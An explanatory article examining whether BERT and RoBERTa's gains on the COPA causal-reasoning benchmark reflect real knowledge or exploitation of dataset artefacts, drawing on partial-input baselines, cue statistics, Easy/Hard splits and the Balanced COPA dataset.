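# Did BERT and RoBERTa learn causal reasoning, or did they exploit dataset artefacts?

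## The COPA test, the two models and the size of their gains

BERT and RoBERTa are language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text by guessing missing words. Researchers at Google published BERT in October 2018, and a group at Facebook and the University of Washington published RoBERTa in July 2019. Both models raised scores on many tests of language understanding, including COPA (the Choice of Plausible Alternatives), which asks about the causes and effects of everyday events. The best score on COPA rose from 59% in 2011 to 71% in 2017, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa reached about 90%. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the jump came from some knowledge of causes or from skill at spotting accidental patterns in the way people had written the questions.

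### What COPA asks

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon introduced COPA in 2011. Each question has a one-sentence premise and two alternatives, and the task is to pick the more plausible cause or effect of the premise. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012), the report on a public contest based on the test, gives an example in which a man loses his balance on a ladder. The question asks what happened as a result, and the alternatives are "He fell off the ladder" and "He climbed up the ladder". Both are possible, but people pick the fall without effort. Half of the questions ask for an effect, like this one, and the other half ask for a cause. In one of those, a man has fallen unconscious, and the alternatives are that an assailant hit him on the head or took his wallet.

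COPA has 1,000 questions. *UTDHLT* (Goodwin, Rink and colleagues, 2012), the paper by the only team to finish the contest, reports that their topics come from personal stories on weblogs and a Library of Congress list of subject terms for pictures. COPA's creators wrote the wrong alternatives to hinder "purely associative methods", meaning programs that only check which words tend to appear together. They also shuffled the position of the right answer, so always choosing the first alternative does no better than guessing.

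People score close to 100% on COPA, partly because questions that raters disagreed on were replaced. Two raters disagreed on 26 of the original 1,000, and new questions on which they agreed took their place. COPA therefore contains few questions that people find doubtful, so when a program answers incorrectly, the right answer is usually obvious to people.

COPA has 500 development questions and 500 test questions. The contest had no training set, because its organisers wanted entrants to find a source of causal knowledge for themselves. Later systems that learn from labelled examples trained on the 500 development questions. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) then included COPA in *SuperGLUE*, a benchmark of eight language tasks that they judged too hard for the machines of the day but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. Their version sets aside 100 of the 500 training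 questions for tuning.

### Scoring by word counts

Most of the early systems relied on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, a measure of how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

PMI(x; y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of the two words in a large collection of text, and p(x, y) is how often they appear together within a window of, say, 25 words. If the words are independent, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is zero. The PMI rises as the words appear together more often than chance would predict. To answer a COPA question, a program computes the PMI between words in the premise and words in each alternative, combines the values, and picks the alternative with the higher score.

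Goodwin and colleagues worked with pairs of short phrases and kept only the highest value for each alternative. One of their examples has a girl who wants to wear earrings, and the options are that she got her ears pierced or got a tattoo. "Wear earrings" with "pierced ears" gives −10.9, and the best match for the tattoo gives −12.8, so the program correctly picks the piercing. (Their way of counting pushes every value down, which is harmless because only the ranking matters.)

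The kind of text used to compute PMI affected accuracy much more than the amount. Using 16 gigabytes of Project Gutenberg books gave 58.8%. *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* (Gordon, Bejan and Sagae, 2011) reports 65.4% using weblogs, where people write about the sort of events that COPA asks about. About one million of these stories gave 65.2%, and using ten times as many added only 0.2 points.

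The plain PMI formula gives the same number when x and y are swapped, so it cannot tell a cause from an effect. Some versions count only the cases where x comes before y, assuming that stories mention causes first. *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts* (Luo, Sha and colleagues, 2016) points out another weakness. In a question about knocking on a neighbour's door, the correct answer is that the neighbour invited the visitor in, and the wrong one is that the neighbour left her house. "Door" and "house" often occur together, which makes the program more likely to choose the wrong answer. Luo and colleagues therefore counted only words on either side of an explicit causal phrase such as "because" or "leads to", across 1.6 billion web pages, and recorded which side was the cause. This raised the score to 70.2%. Sasaki and colleagues added multi-word expressions in 2017 and reached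 71.4%.

In 2012, when the best systems still scored in the low-to-mid sixties, Gordon and colleagues doubted that large text collections could readily supply what COPA requires. They expected programs would have to move towards automated reasoning and imagine the chains of events around a premise, as readers do, but within seven years this proved wrong as a forecast of scores.

### How BERT and RoBERTa learned, and how they answer

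Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained BERT on unlabelled text, using 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. This stage, called pretraining, consisted of two exercises. In the first, they picked 15% of the words at random, hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In the second, next-sentence prediction, the network received two passages and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the original text. In half the pairs it did, and in the other half the second passage was chosen at random from elsewhere. The finished network got 97 to 98% of these pairs right. However, a random passage is usually about a different topic, so the network could get many pairs right just by matching topics. The exercise also never required it to distinguish a pair of sentences in the right order from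 the same pair reversed.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but changed its training because they had concluded that BERT was undertrained. They raised the amount of text from 16 gigabytes to over 160, trained for longer and in larger batches, and chose a new set of words to hide each time a passage was repeated. They dropped next-sentence prediction after finding that results without it were as good or slightly better. The added text was mostly news and web pages, but 31 gigabytes of it came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for a story-like style. That may have helped with COPA, as weblog stories had helped PMI. The large versions of the two models are almost the same size, with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers) in BERT and 355 million in RoBERTa.

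The second stage is fine-tuning, further training on labelled examples of one task. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, describe how they did it for COPA. They turned each question into two sentence pairs, one for each alternative. If the question asks for an effect, the premise comes first and the alternative second:

- The man lost his balance on the ladder. He fell off the ladder.
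- The man lost his balance on the ladder. He climbed up the ladder.

If the question asks for a cause, the alternative comes first and the premise second. The supposed cause therefore always precedes the supposed effect. The input does not contain the words "cause" or "effect", so only the order of the two sentences indicates which one the model is supposed to find.

The network converts each pair into a list of 1,024 numbers, z, and a small added layer converts the list into a score:

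s = w · z + b

The weights w and the constant b are new, and fine-tuning has to learn them from the COPA questions. The alternative with the higher score is the model's answer. During training, the two scores become probabilities through the softmax function, which for the first alternative gives

P(1) = exp(s₁) / ( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) )

and the training procedure adjusts w, b and all the pretrained parameters to raise the probability of the right alternative. The network scores each alternative separately and never compares the two directly. If some word happens to be more common in right answers, the network can learn to add a little to the score of any alternative that contains it, whatever the premise.

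Fine-tuning on only 500 questions can hardly teach a model that people who lose their balance fall, so that kind of knowledge has to come from pretraining. But 500 questions may well be enough for a model to learn to favour answers that contain certain common words.

### The scores

| System | Accuracy on COPA (%) | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50 | |
| PMI, Project Gutenberg books | 58.8 | Gordon and colleagues |
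| PMI on phrases, news text | 61.8 | Goodwin and colleagues |
| The same plus three other features | 63.4 | Goodwin and colleagues |
| PMI, 10.4 million weblog stories | 65.4 | Gordon and colleagues |
| Word pairs joined by causal phrases | 70.2 | Luo and colleagues |
| Causal phrases plus multi-word expressions | 71.4 | Kavumba and colleagues, citing Sasaki |
| BERT-large, four laboratories | 70.5, 75.0, 75.4, 76.5 | Kavumba and colleagues |
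| RoBERTa-large, two results | 87.7, 90.6 | Kavumba and colleagues |
| DeBERTa, single model | 96.8 | *DeBERTa* (2020) |
| DeBERTa, several models combined | 98.4 | *DeBERTa* (2020) |
| People | 99 to 100 | Gordon and colleagues; SuperGLUE |

On COPA alone, BERT's gain over the best word-counting system was modest. BERT's best figure, 76.5%, is an average over three training runs that varied by 2.7 points. That is about 25 more right answers than the best word-counting system on a test of 500 questions, and BERT's lowest figure is below that system's. The comparison also favours BERT somewhat, because BERT trained on labelled COPA questions and the word-counting systems made little or no use of them.

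RoBERTa scored 87.7%, answering about 80 more questions correctly than the best word-counting system and 56 more than BERT. The two models share an architecture and went through nearly the same fine-tuning, so most of the difference between them probably comes from pretraining.

*DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a successor to BERT and RoBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters that keeps a word's meaning and its position in separate vectors. By January 2021, a combination of such models had reached 98.4% on COPA, or eight wrong answers out of 500. The test has been all but solved since then, and it can no longer do much to distinguish between good models. Even a perfect score, however, would not show what the scores measure.

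### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Questioners tensed while they waited and unintentionally relaxed when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped there. The answers were correct and von Osten was not cheating, but Hans got them by watching people, without doing any arithmetic.

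The equivalent in machine learning is a dataset artefact, a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer but is unrelated to the skill the dataset is meant to test. A cue is an artefact simple enough to name, such as a word that appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Artefacts are easy to create by accident, because someone who writes a thousand right answers and a thousand wrong ones will fall into habits, which may differ between the two. COPA's safeguards against word associations between premise and answer don't prevent patterns within the answers themselves. Kavumba and colleagues, whose paper's title refers to Clever Hans, found cues there.

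### What "causal reasoning" could mean

Whether a pattern counts as an artefact depends on what the skill is, and people use "causal reasoning" for at least three different abilities.

The weakest of these is picking related events. One question on COPA's official page, Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, is whether tipping a bottle makes the liquid in it pour out or freeze. A program can answer it by knowing that tipping and pouring go together, without knowing which causes the other.

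Some COPA questions test whether a model can tell cause from effect, though others, like the one about the bottle, can be answered without doing so. Being robbed of a wallet fits with lying unconscious on the ground, but the theft usually comes afterwards, so it is a poor answer to a question about the cause. The ladder question also depends on the order of events, because people climb a ladder before they lose their balance on it. Word counts can capture causal direction too. Luo and colleagues compared their causal word pairs with 894 pairs that human annotators had labelled, such as wine and headache, and agreed with the annotators on which word was the cause in 80.1% of them.

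The most demanding ability is predicting what an intervention would change. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | low reading) is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than P(storm). COPA barely tests this ability. Although tipping a bottle is an action, a program that has only learned what usually accompanies tipped bottles will give the same answer as one that has learned what tipping causes.

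Explanations of the 2019 gains differ over which of these abilities, if any, the models acquired, and the right explanation may differ between BERT and RoBERTa. The models may have exploited artefacts, so that their scores owe more to telltale patterns in COPA's answers than to any knowledge of events. They may have learned the task, at least in part, by drawing on what pretraining taught them about everyday life. Or they may have learned which events go together without learning which causes which.

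## The case that the models exploit artefacts

The strongest evidence that BERT could score well without the intended skill comes from a test of reasoning about arguments, which two researchers analysed a few months before anyone searched COPA for cues. BERT came close to the average human score, but fell to chance once the researchers balanced the wording of the right and wrong answers. COPA also offers two answers per question, and its wrong answers were also written by people, so BERT's scores on it may reflect similar cues.

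### A test of arguments

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the assumption, usually unspoken, that connects the reason to the claim. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" relies on the warrant that getting wet is bad. If getting wet were good, the rain would be a reason not to take one. The model must pick the only warrant of the two that makes the reason support the claim.

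In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that they all do, in which case people would have no real choice and the reason would support the opposite claim. Answering properly seems to require some knowledge of search engines, monopolies and what makes a choice meaningful.

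In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) built the test from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Paid online workers picked out the reasons in the comments and then wrote the warrants, starting with the wrong one. One reader wanted declawing cats to be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. The wrong warrant, "most house cats don't face enemies", makes this reason support the opposite claim. Workers then had to change the wrong warrant as little as possible to make it right, which here gives "most house cats face enemies". The test has 1,970 questions, with 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing. People who tried a sample of the test questions averaged about 80%, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 91%.

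In a 2018 contest on this test, nearly all the systems scored below 60%, and the winner scored 71%. BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, but its median score was 71%, no better than the contest winner's. Five of the 20 runs learned little, a known problem when BERT is trained on small datasets. Niven and Kao found even the median score hard to believe, because nobody had supplied BERT with the necessary knowledge of the world, so they looked for another explanation.

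### How much a single word can give away

They began by counting words. For any word k, they defined three quantities over the n questions of a dataset:

- Applicability, α, is the number of questions in which k occurs in one candidate answer and not in the other.
- Productivity, π, is the share of those α questions in which the candidate containing k is the right one.
- Coverage, ξ, is α / n, the share of all questions to which the cue applies.

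With two candidates, a word with a productivity of 50% is useless for choosing between them. Above 50%, a program can beat chance by choosing the candidate that contains the word, and below 50%, by choosing the other one.

The three measures also give the score that a program would get from one word and nothing else. Suppose it picks the candidate with the word wherever the cue applies and guesses on the remaining questions. Then

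accuracy = ξ · π + (1 − ξ) · ½ = ½ + ξ · (π − ½)

so the gain over guessing is coverage times the amount by which productivity exceeds one half. The strongest single word that Niven and Kao found was "not". The last column below applies the formula to their figures.

| Part of the argument dataset | Productivity of "not" (%) | Coverage (%) | Gain over guessing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
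| Training | 65 | 66 | 9.9 |
| Development | 62 | 44 | 5.3 |
| Test | 52 | 77 | 1.5 |
| All | 61 | 64 | 7.0 |

The cue probably comes from how the workers wrote the warrants. Adding or removing a "not" is often the smallest change that reverses a sentence's meaning, and the workers apparently added one more often than they removed one. Habernal and colleagues had already suspected that the rewriting might leave traces. One of their baselines, a simple language model, used only the two warrants and picked the less natural-sounding one, since an edited sentence might be slightly less coherent. It got 62% of the development questions right, but only 50% of the test questions.

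"Not" has the same weakness. A model could learn to rely on it in training, where it adds almost ten points to accuracy, but it adds only about 1.5 on the test questions. A program that always chose the warrant with "not" would score between 51 and 52% on the test. It would get the Google question right but miss one about whether marijuana leads to harder drugs, where the right warrant is that milk is similar to marijuana and the wrong one is that milk is not marijuana. So although "not" is the best-known cue in this literature, it can explain very little of a 77% test score. Niven and Kao found that other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", were also somewhat predictive, as were pairs like "will not" and "cannot", but they did not calculate how much accuracy all these cues would give together.

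### Warrants without arguments

A more direct way to test how much the warrants reveal about the answer is to train a model on them alone. Such a model is a partial-input baseline, meaning that it is trained and tested with part of each question removed so that the intended reasoning is impossible. Without the claim and the reason, the model cannot use the argument to choose a warrant. Niven and Kao trained BERT this way and also tried removing only the claim or only the reason.

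| What BERT received | Median run (%) | Best run (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 |

BERT's best score on the test questions was 77% with the full input and 71% with the warrants alone. Adding the reasons to the warrants raised the best score by four points, and adding the claims raised it by two. Because these gains add up to the six-point difference, Niven and Kao concluded that cues explain all of BERT's performance.

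That last step is less reliable than the rest. It adds up differences between the best of 20 runs in each condition, and the best run depends partly on luck. In the median run, adding the reason or the claim lowered the score, probably because more of those runs failed to train. The sum is also valid only if the reasons and the claims contribute independently. However, the main finding doesn't depend on this sum. A typical run scored 67.5% with the warrants alone and 71.2% with the complete argument, so seeing the rest of the argument added less than four points.

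The warrant-only score also shows that most of BERT's gain came from cues nobody has identified, since "not" is worth only 1.5 points on the test and BERT gained 21. Niven and Kao found that BERT depended less on "not" than two simpler networks did on the questions that were easy for their models. It had apparently learned when to ignore the word and use something else. A more capable network can therefore be better at exploiting artefacts, in which case its higher score does not show that it is closer to the intended skill.

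### The balanced argument test

If BERT was relying on the wording of the warrants, its score should collapse when the wording no longer helps identify the right one. The wrong warrant in each question is the right one for the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the answer reversed. In the copy of the Google question, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

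Each warrant is then right in one version of a question and wrong in the other. A program that looks only at the warrants gives the same answer to both versions, so it scores 50% whatever cues it has learned. The best run of the warrant-only BERT scored 50.2%. BERT given the claim and reason as well had a median of 50.5% and a best run of 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

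They later corrected one detail. According to the erratum that Niven and Kao published with their code, the models behind the 53% result trained on the original claims, with added copies in which the warrants were swapped, and not on negated claims. They explained that this matters because some cues involve the claim and the warrant together, and negating claims in the test alone does not make a model unlearn them. (They also fixed a bug in the control of random seeds and ran everything again. The best runs came to 77.5% on the original test and 53.9% on the balanced one.)

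The correction weakens the verdict somewhat, because BERT failed on the negated copies without having been trained on any, which is weaker evidence against it than failure after training. The balanced test also depends on a model detecting that a claim has been negated, and *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* raises the possibility that BERT is simply poor at negation. A model could understand some arguments and still miss the "not" that reverses a claim. But a model that misses the "not" has not understood that argument, and whatever the reason BERT failed on the negated copies, the 77% did not measure how well it followed arguments.

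### From one test to a general suspicion

SWAG, another commonsense test, gave a similar result. Introduced in 2018, it asks which of several endings best continues a description of a scene. People scored 88% and the best models at the time scored less than 60%, but BERT then did very well on it. *HellaSwag* (2019), which introduced a harder successor, attributed BERT's success largely to patterns specific to the SWAG dataset that BERT learned during fine-tuning, and called such models "rapid surface learners".

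Benjamin Heinzerling, who also worked on the COPA study, generalised from the argument test in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019). He argued that fine-tuning equally reinforces accidental and intended patterns if they predict the answer. He proposed assuming that a high-scoring model has learned nothing useful until someone shows otherwise. He wanted dataset makers to routinely run checks, such as hiding part of the input, shuffling the words or assigning random labels, to see whether the score drops as it should.

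This puts the burden of proof on whoever says that BERT or RoBERTa learned about causes. It is a sensible default given how often researchers had found artefacts by 2019, but it doesn't show how large the artefacts in a particular dataset are, so researchers had to measure those in COPA.

### Cues in COPA's answers

Kavumba and colleagues computed Niven and Kao's three measures on the 500 COPA questions used for training. The words that apply to the most questions were very ordinary. The formula again gives the gains below for a program that chooses or avoids the alternative containing the word.

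| Word | Questions it applies to | Productivity (%) | Coverage (%) | Best rule | Gain over guessing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 106 | 57.5 | 21.2 | choose | 1.6 |
| the | 85 | 38.8 | 17.0 | avoid | 1.9 |
| to | 82 | 40.2 | 16.4 | avoid | 1.6 |
| was | 55 | 61.8 | 11.0 | choose | 1.3 |
| in | 47 | 55.3 | 9.4 | choose | 0.5 |

In one question, a woman hums to herself, and the model must choose between two possible causes, "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous". Only the first, which is correct, contains the word "a", so a model with a slight preference for that word would answer correctly without relating mood to humming.

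These cues are much weaker than "not" was in the argument training set. The alternative with "a" is right in 61 cases out of 106. Random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so some of the many words in the dataset would look this good by chance. Even if the five words never overlapped and every rule carried over perfectly to new questions, a program using all of them would reach only about 57% accuracy.

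To test whether the answers contain further clues, Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa as an answer-only model, which was given the two alternatives without the premise. It got 59.6% of the test questions right on average over three runs. That is 298 out of 500, while guessing would get about 250, typically give or take 11, so the difference is far too large to be luck. COPA's answers therefore contain information about which one is right. Word counts explain part of this, and word frequency may explain some, though a classifier that used only word frequency scored 53.5%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

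Other tests had the same problem as COPA. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba et al., 2021) ran the same check on Commonsense Explanation, which asks why a statement such as "He drinks apple" makes no sense and offers three reasons. Guessing gives 33%, but RoBERTa-large got 85% without seeing the statement. "Not" was again the most useful word, since the right reason is often that something can *not* happen. The problem persists in newer models, which still do well on current multiple-choice tests from the choices alone, although *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) warns that they sometimes do so by legitimate means, such as inferring the missing question.

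### Easy and Hard questions

An answer-only score shows that cues exist, but not that a model uses them when it can also see the premise. To test whether models do, Kavumba and colleagues split the 500 test questions into an Easy subset, the 190 questions that the answer-only RoBERTa got right in all three runs, and a Hard subset of the other 310. A model that relies on the same cues should do better on the Easy questions.

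The table gives their results for systems with and without training on COPA. "Next-sentence score" refers to pretrained BERT with no further training, which picks the alternative it rates as more likely to appear next to the premise. The "frozen" versions train only a final classifier on COPA and leave the pretrained network unchanged.

| System | Learned from COPA's answers | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
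| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMI on phrases | no | 64.7 | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| PMI, weblog stories | no | 65.8 | 65.2 | 0.6 |
| Causal phrases plus multi-word expressions | no | 75.3 | 69.0 | 6.3 |
| BERT-large, next-sentence score | no | 66.9 | 62.1 | 4.8 |
| BERT-large, frozen | final classifier | 80.5 | 66.3 | 14.2 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | yes | 83.9 | 71.9 | 12.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, frozen | final classifier | 79.6 | 74.4 | 5.2 |
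| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | yes | 91.6 | 85.3 | 6.3 |

BERT's results look like what the artefact reading predicts. Before any training on COPA, BERT-large scores about 5 points higher on Easy questions than on Hard ones. Training only a classifier on top of it widens the gap to 14 points, and about two thirds of the extra right answers are on Easy questions, although there are fewer of those. Fine-tuning the whole model raises both scores and leaves a gap of 12 points. Something BERT learned from the 500 training questions helped it mainly on questions where the answer choices alone were enough to pick the right one.

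The evidence on RoBERTa is less clear. The paper's abstract says that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on superficial cues, but the body says that its 6.3-point gap suggests some reliance. That gap is statistically significant, as BERT's is. When Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, the gap was 6.6 points for the large version of RoBERTa and 8.7 points for the smaller one.

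The word-counting system of Sasaki and colleagues has exactly the same gap between its Easy and Hard scores as fine-tuned RoBERTa, which supports the abstract. That system never trained on COPA, so it cannot have learned cues from COPA's right answers, and some of the Easy questions may just be easier. But a gap in percentage points shrinks as scores approach 100%, so it may be fairer to compare error rates. RoBERTa gets 14.7% of the Hard questions wrong and 8.4% of the Easy ones, a ratio of 1.75. BERT gets 28.1% and 16.1% wrong, which is again a ratio of 1.75. The ratio for Sasaki and colleagues' system is about 1.26. By this measure, RoBERTa's errors are as skewed towards the Hard questions as BERT's, and both models' errors are more skewed than those of a system that could not have learned the cues.

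Some evidence also suggests that RoBERTa's gap between Easy and Hard questions grows with training. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) trained RoBERTa on far fewer COPA questions, using prompting, which rewrites each question as a fill-in-the-blank exercise so that the model can use its existing ability to predict missing words. With 8 training questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the Easy subset and 77.4% on the Hard one. With 100, it scored 84.6% and 80.0%. The gap grew from 1.7 to 4.6 points, but not steadily, and results varied enough between runs that the trend is only suggestive. If the trend is real, RoBERTa began with little preference for COPA's cues and learned one from the training questions, while also getting better at the Hard questions.

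### Questions on which the cues mislead

The Hard questions seem to contain superficial cues, although Kavumba and colleagues describe them as having none. The answer-only RoBERTa got about 298 questions right in an average run. If the same three runs produced the split, 190 of these are the Easy questions, which it got right every time. That leaves 108 right answers among the 310 Hard questions, or 35%. A model that sees only the answers should get about half the questions right if they contain no cues.

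Some of the shortfall follows from how the questions were split. Removing every question that a model got right in all three runs lowers its score on the rest, even if those right answers were luck. But if the runs had agreed only as often as chance allows, the score on the Hard questions would be about 49%. The actual score was 35%, which means that about two of the three runs preferred the wrong answer on an average Hard question, so the runs must have made many of the same mistakes.

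The Hard subset probably mixes questions that have no useful cue with many whose cue points to the wrong alternative, as "a" does in 45 of the 106 training questions to which it applies. A model that relies on cues gains on the Easy questions and loses on the Hard questions with misleading cues. The gap between the subsets includes both effects, so it is better evidence of whether a model uses cues than of how much they add to its overall score. Because there are more Hard questions than Easy ones, the losses could cancel nearly all of the gains even when the gap is large.

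BERT scored 71.9% and RoBERTa 85.3% on the Hard questions, where the wording of the answers was, on the whole, a bad guide to which one was correct. Neither model could have scored that high by relying on the answers' wording alone, as the answer-only model does.

### How much of the score the cues can explain

Subtracting a model's score on the Hard questions from its overall score gives a generous estimate of how much the cues add. This assumes that without cues the model would have done no better on the Easy questions than on the Hard ones, and it ignores any Hard questions the model got wrong because of the cues. The difference is 4.6 points for BERT, or 23 of the 500 questions, and 2.4 points for RoBERTa, or 12 questions.

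For BERT, 4.6 points matter a great deal, because it leads the best word-counting system by only 5.1. Kavumba and colleagues attribute this lead almost entirely to the Easy subset. That is a little too strong, because about 9 of the roughly 25 extra questions that BERT got right were Hard and about 16 were Easy. But the Easy subset makes up only 38% of the test, and without its advantage there BERT would have been roughly level with the word-counting system. It is therefore quite plausible that BERT's *progress* on COPA owed much to artefacts.

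RoBERTa's progress does not fit this explanation. It beat the same word-counting system by 16.3 points on both the Easy and the Hard questions, so the gain since 2017 was just as large where the cues were a poor guide.

The contrast with the other two tests is also large. The table compares a model's score when given only the answers with its score when given the complete question. The last column shows the answers-only score as a share of the complete-question score, after subtracting the score for guessing.

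| Test and model | Guessing (%) | Answers only (%) | Complete question (%) | Share of the gain over guessing (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument test, BERT (best runs) | 50 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 79 |
| Commonsense Explanation, RoBERTa | 33.3 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 86 |
| COPA, RoBERTa | 50 | 59.6 | 87.7 | 25 |

An answer-only model may miss artefacts that are visible only when the premise and the answer appear together. Kavumba and colleagues looked for these in 2022 by shuffling the words within each COPA answer, so that "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still got 78% right, which they took as a sign of further superficial cues. They then collected the questions that most of the models given shuffled answers had got wrong. The prompted RoBERTa scored only 54 to 58% on these, even with the words in their normal order.

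This argument is weaker than it looks. A shuffled answer still contains "flu", and knowing that flu goes with cancelled parties is knowledge about the world, the kind that the word-counting systems also used. It may fall short of causal reasoning, but it is not an artefact of how people wrote the dataset. The low score on the remaining questions has the same flaw as the Hard subset, because the researchers selected those questions for RoBERTa getting them wrong.

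The baseline for artefacts in the answers themselves is still 59.6%. On a test of 500 questions, RoBERTa's 87.7% is about 140 more right answers than that, and BERT's 76.5% is about 85 more. Neither model could have got those extra answers from the wording of the alternatives alone.

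## The case that the models learn the task when cues are removed

If BERT and RoBERTa depend on the wording of COPA's answers, they should do worse after training on questions where the wording doesn't help identify the right answer. Kavumba and colleagues tested this in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* by doubling the COPA training set so that each answer was right once and wrong once, then retraining both models. BERT's overall score fell by two points and RoBERTa's rose by about one. They concluded that BERT "learns the task to a certain degree when forced to". The claim that BERT learns the task to a certain degree is better supported than the claim that it has to be forced to.

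### Building Balanced COPA

The enlarged dataset, Balanced COPA, adds a mirrored instance for each of the 500 training questions. Each mirrored instance keeps the original two answers but changes the premise so that the wrong answer becomes right. For example, one original question gives the premise "The stain came out of the shirt" and asks for the cause. The right answer is "I bleached the shirt" and the wrong one is "I patched the shirt". The mirrored instance changes the premise to "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", which makes "I patched the shirt" the right answer.

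Niven and Kao could mirror the argument test by negating its claims. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2020) note in *Balanced COPA* that simple negation does not work for COPA. For example, a stain that did *not* come out is no sign that anyone patched the shirt. Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing therefore wrote the new premises by hand. Under the guidelines, they had to reuse as many words of the old premise as possible, match its length and style, and avoid slang. The new premise also had to share few words with the answers and have no direct association with the right one.

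The writers could not always do all of this. "Hole" and "patched" are obviously associated. In another pair, the old premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the new one, "The garden looked well-groomed", keeps none of its nouns or verbs. Balancing prevents a model from identifying the right answer by the wording of the answers alone, but it leaves associations between premise and answer in place. Other researchers later found that it can even strengthen a model's reliance on similarity of meaning.

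To check the quality of the mirrored questions, Kavumba and colleagues gave paid online workers 100 of them and 100 originals, with three workers answering each question. The majority answer was right for all 100 originals and 97 of the mirrored questions. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.973 for the originals and 0.798 for the mirrored questions. With two options per question, these values imply that the workers disagreed on about 2 of the originals and about 15 of the mirrored questions.

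Some of the disagreement comes from questions that are easy to misread. One original premise is "I received a package in the mail", and the correct effect is that the package made the narrator curious. The mirrored premise changes "a package" to "*someone's* package", so the correct effect becomes taking it to the post office. A reader who misses that change will choose the wrong answer. The mirrored questions are therefore slightly harder or less clear than the originals, though people still answer nearly all of them correctly.

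### Why the cues stop working

Suppose a model prefers one answer to the other by some amount d = s₁ − s₂ that depends only on the answers and not on the premise. If the first answer is right in the original question and the second is right in the mirrored one, the training loss for the two together is

log(1 + exp(−d)) + log(1 + exp(d))

This is smallest when d = 0. Any preference for one answer that ignores the premise lowers the loss on one question but raises it by more on the other, so training pushes the preference towards zero. The model can reduce the loss further only by using the premise.

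Balanced COPA's guarantee covers only cues within the answers. The slides for a talk on *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* state that the dataset contains no superficial cues, but add "(hopefully)".

### Results of retraining

Kavumba and colleagues trained the models on Balanced COPA and tested them on the 500 original test questions, using the same split into Easy questions, where the answer choices alone had been enough to pick the right one, and Hard ones. They held back a tenth of the training data to choose the best version of each model, keeping each original question and its mirrored copy together. Because Balanced COPA has twice as many questions as COPA, they also trained on half of it. All figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds, and the number after ± is the spread between runs.

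| Model and training set | Overall (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large, COPA (500) | 76.5 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 4.4 | 71.9 ± 2.5 |
| BERT-large, Balanced COPA (1,000) | 74.5 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.4 | 74.4 ± 0.9 |
| BERT-large, half of Balanced COPA (500) | 74.3 ± 2.2 | 76.8 ± 1.9 | 72.8 ± 3.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, COPA (500) | 87.7 ± 0.9 | 91.6 ± 1.1 | 85.3 ± 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, Balanced COPA (1,000) | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 2.1 | 89.0 ± 0.8 |
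| RoBERTa-large, half of Balanced COPA (500) | 86.1 ± 2.2 | 87.4 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 2.9 |

After training on all of Balanced COPA, each model does equally well on the Easy and Hard questions. Most of BERT's original 12-point gap must therefore have come from cues it learned from COPA's answers. If the Easy questions were simply much easier, BERT should still do better on them after balanced training. RoBERTa's 6-point gap also disappears, which suggests that it had been using the cues too.

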